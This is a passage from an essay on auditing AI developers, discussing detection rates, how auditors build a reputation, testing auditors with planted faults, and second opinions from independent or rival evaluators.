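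Some information is still likely to be lost at every step. Suppose an auditor has a 70% chance each of being shown the relevant evidence, recognising a breach in it, and being able to tell the public clearly. Outsiders then learn of only about 34% of breaches. In the extension of Barro and Gordon's example, with distrust lasting one period, detection at that rate raises the lowest inflation a bank can credibly promise from 0.53% to 5.3%. An audit that seems fairly reliable at every stage could therefore leave a promise much weaker than direct observation would.

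Cotra goes further and thinks that people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement. Accounting rules improved partly because many people could read the accounts of failed companies and argue about what the auditors should have noticed. If only six people have seen the evidence about a model, very few others can discover that those six misread it.

### Whether auditors can earn a reputation of their own

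Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron went bankrupt in 2001. The bankruptcy revealed how bad Enron's audits had been, and Andersen lost its reputation and stopped auditing public companies the following year. If someone wrongly certifies an AI developer as safe, the mistake may never come to light, or may do so only through a catastrophe.

If outsiders judge auditors by whether their clients have disasters, auditors will earn trust even more slowly than developers do, because a careful developer would probably avoid disasters with a careless auditor too.

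Outsiders could learn much faster which auditors are good by testing them on problems with known answers. A regulator could arrange for a developer to hide some faults in its records, such as an altered test result or a disabled safeguard. Suppose a good auditor finds 80% of these faults, a poor one finds 40%, and an auditor is equally likely to be either. If the auditor finds eight out of ten faults, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to about 97%. A regulator could run this test in a few weeks, without anyone having to come to harm.

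The exercise would measure how well an auditor finds the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. It would be weaker evidence of whether the auditor could recognise an unfamiliar danger, and very weak evidence of whether it would report an unwelcome finding about an important client. A record of published criticism is better evidence of that willingness. METR's February review, for example, shows that METR was willing to embarrass a developer.

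But an auditor could routinely criticize a report's reasoning and still endorse its conclusion every time, which would make the auditor look independent without ever stopping a release. METR's reviews so far fit that pattern, though they are also consistent with the simpler explanation that the risk was low. Outsiders will learn more the first time a reviewer tells a developer that a valuable model is too dangerous to release.

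A second opinion could expose mistakes sooner. If two auditors separately examined the same evidence and reached different conclusions, outsiders would know that at least one was wrong, even without seeing the evidence. Elon Musk has proposed that AI companies test one another's models, according to Rubio-Licht. Rivals have the skill and a reason to look for faults, but they may exaggerate them or go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment. Independent auditors would have less reason to do either, as long as their next contract did not depend on the developer they were judging.
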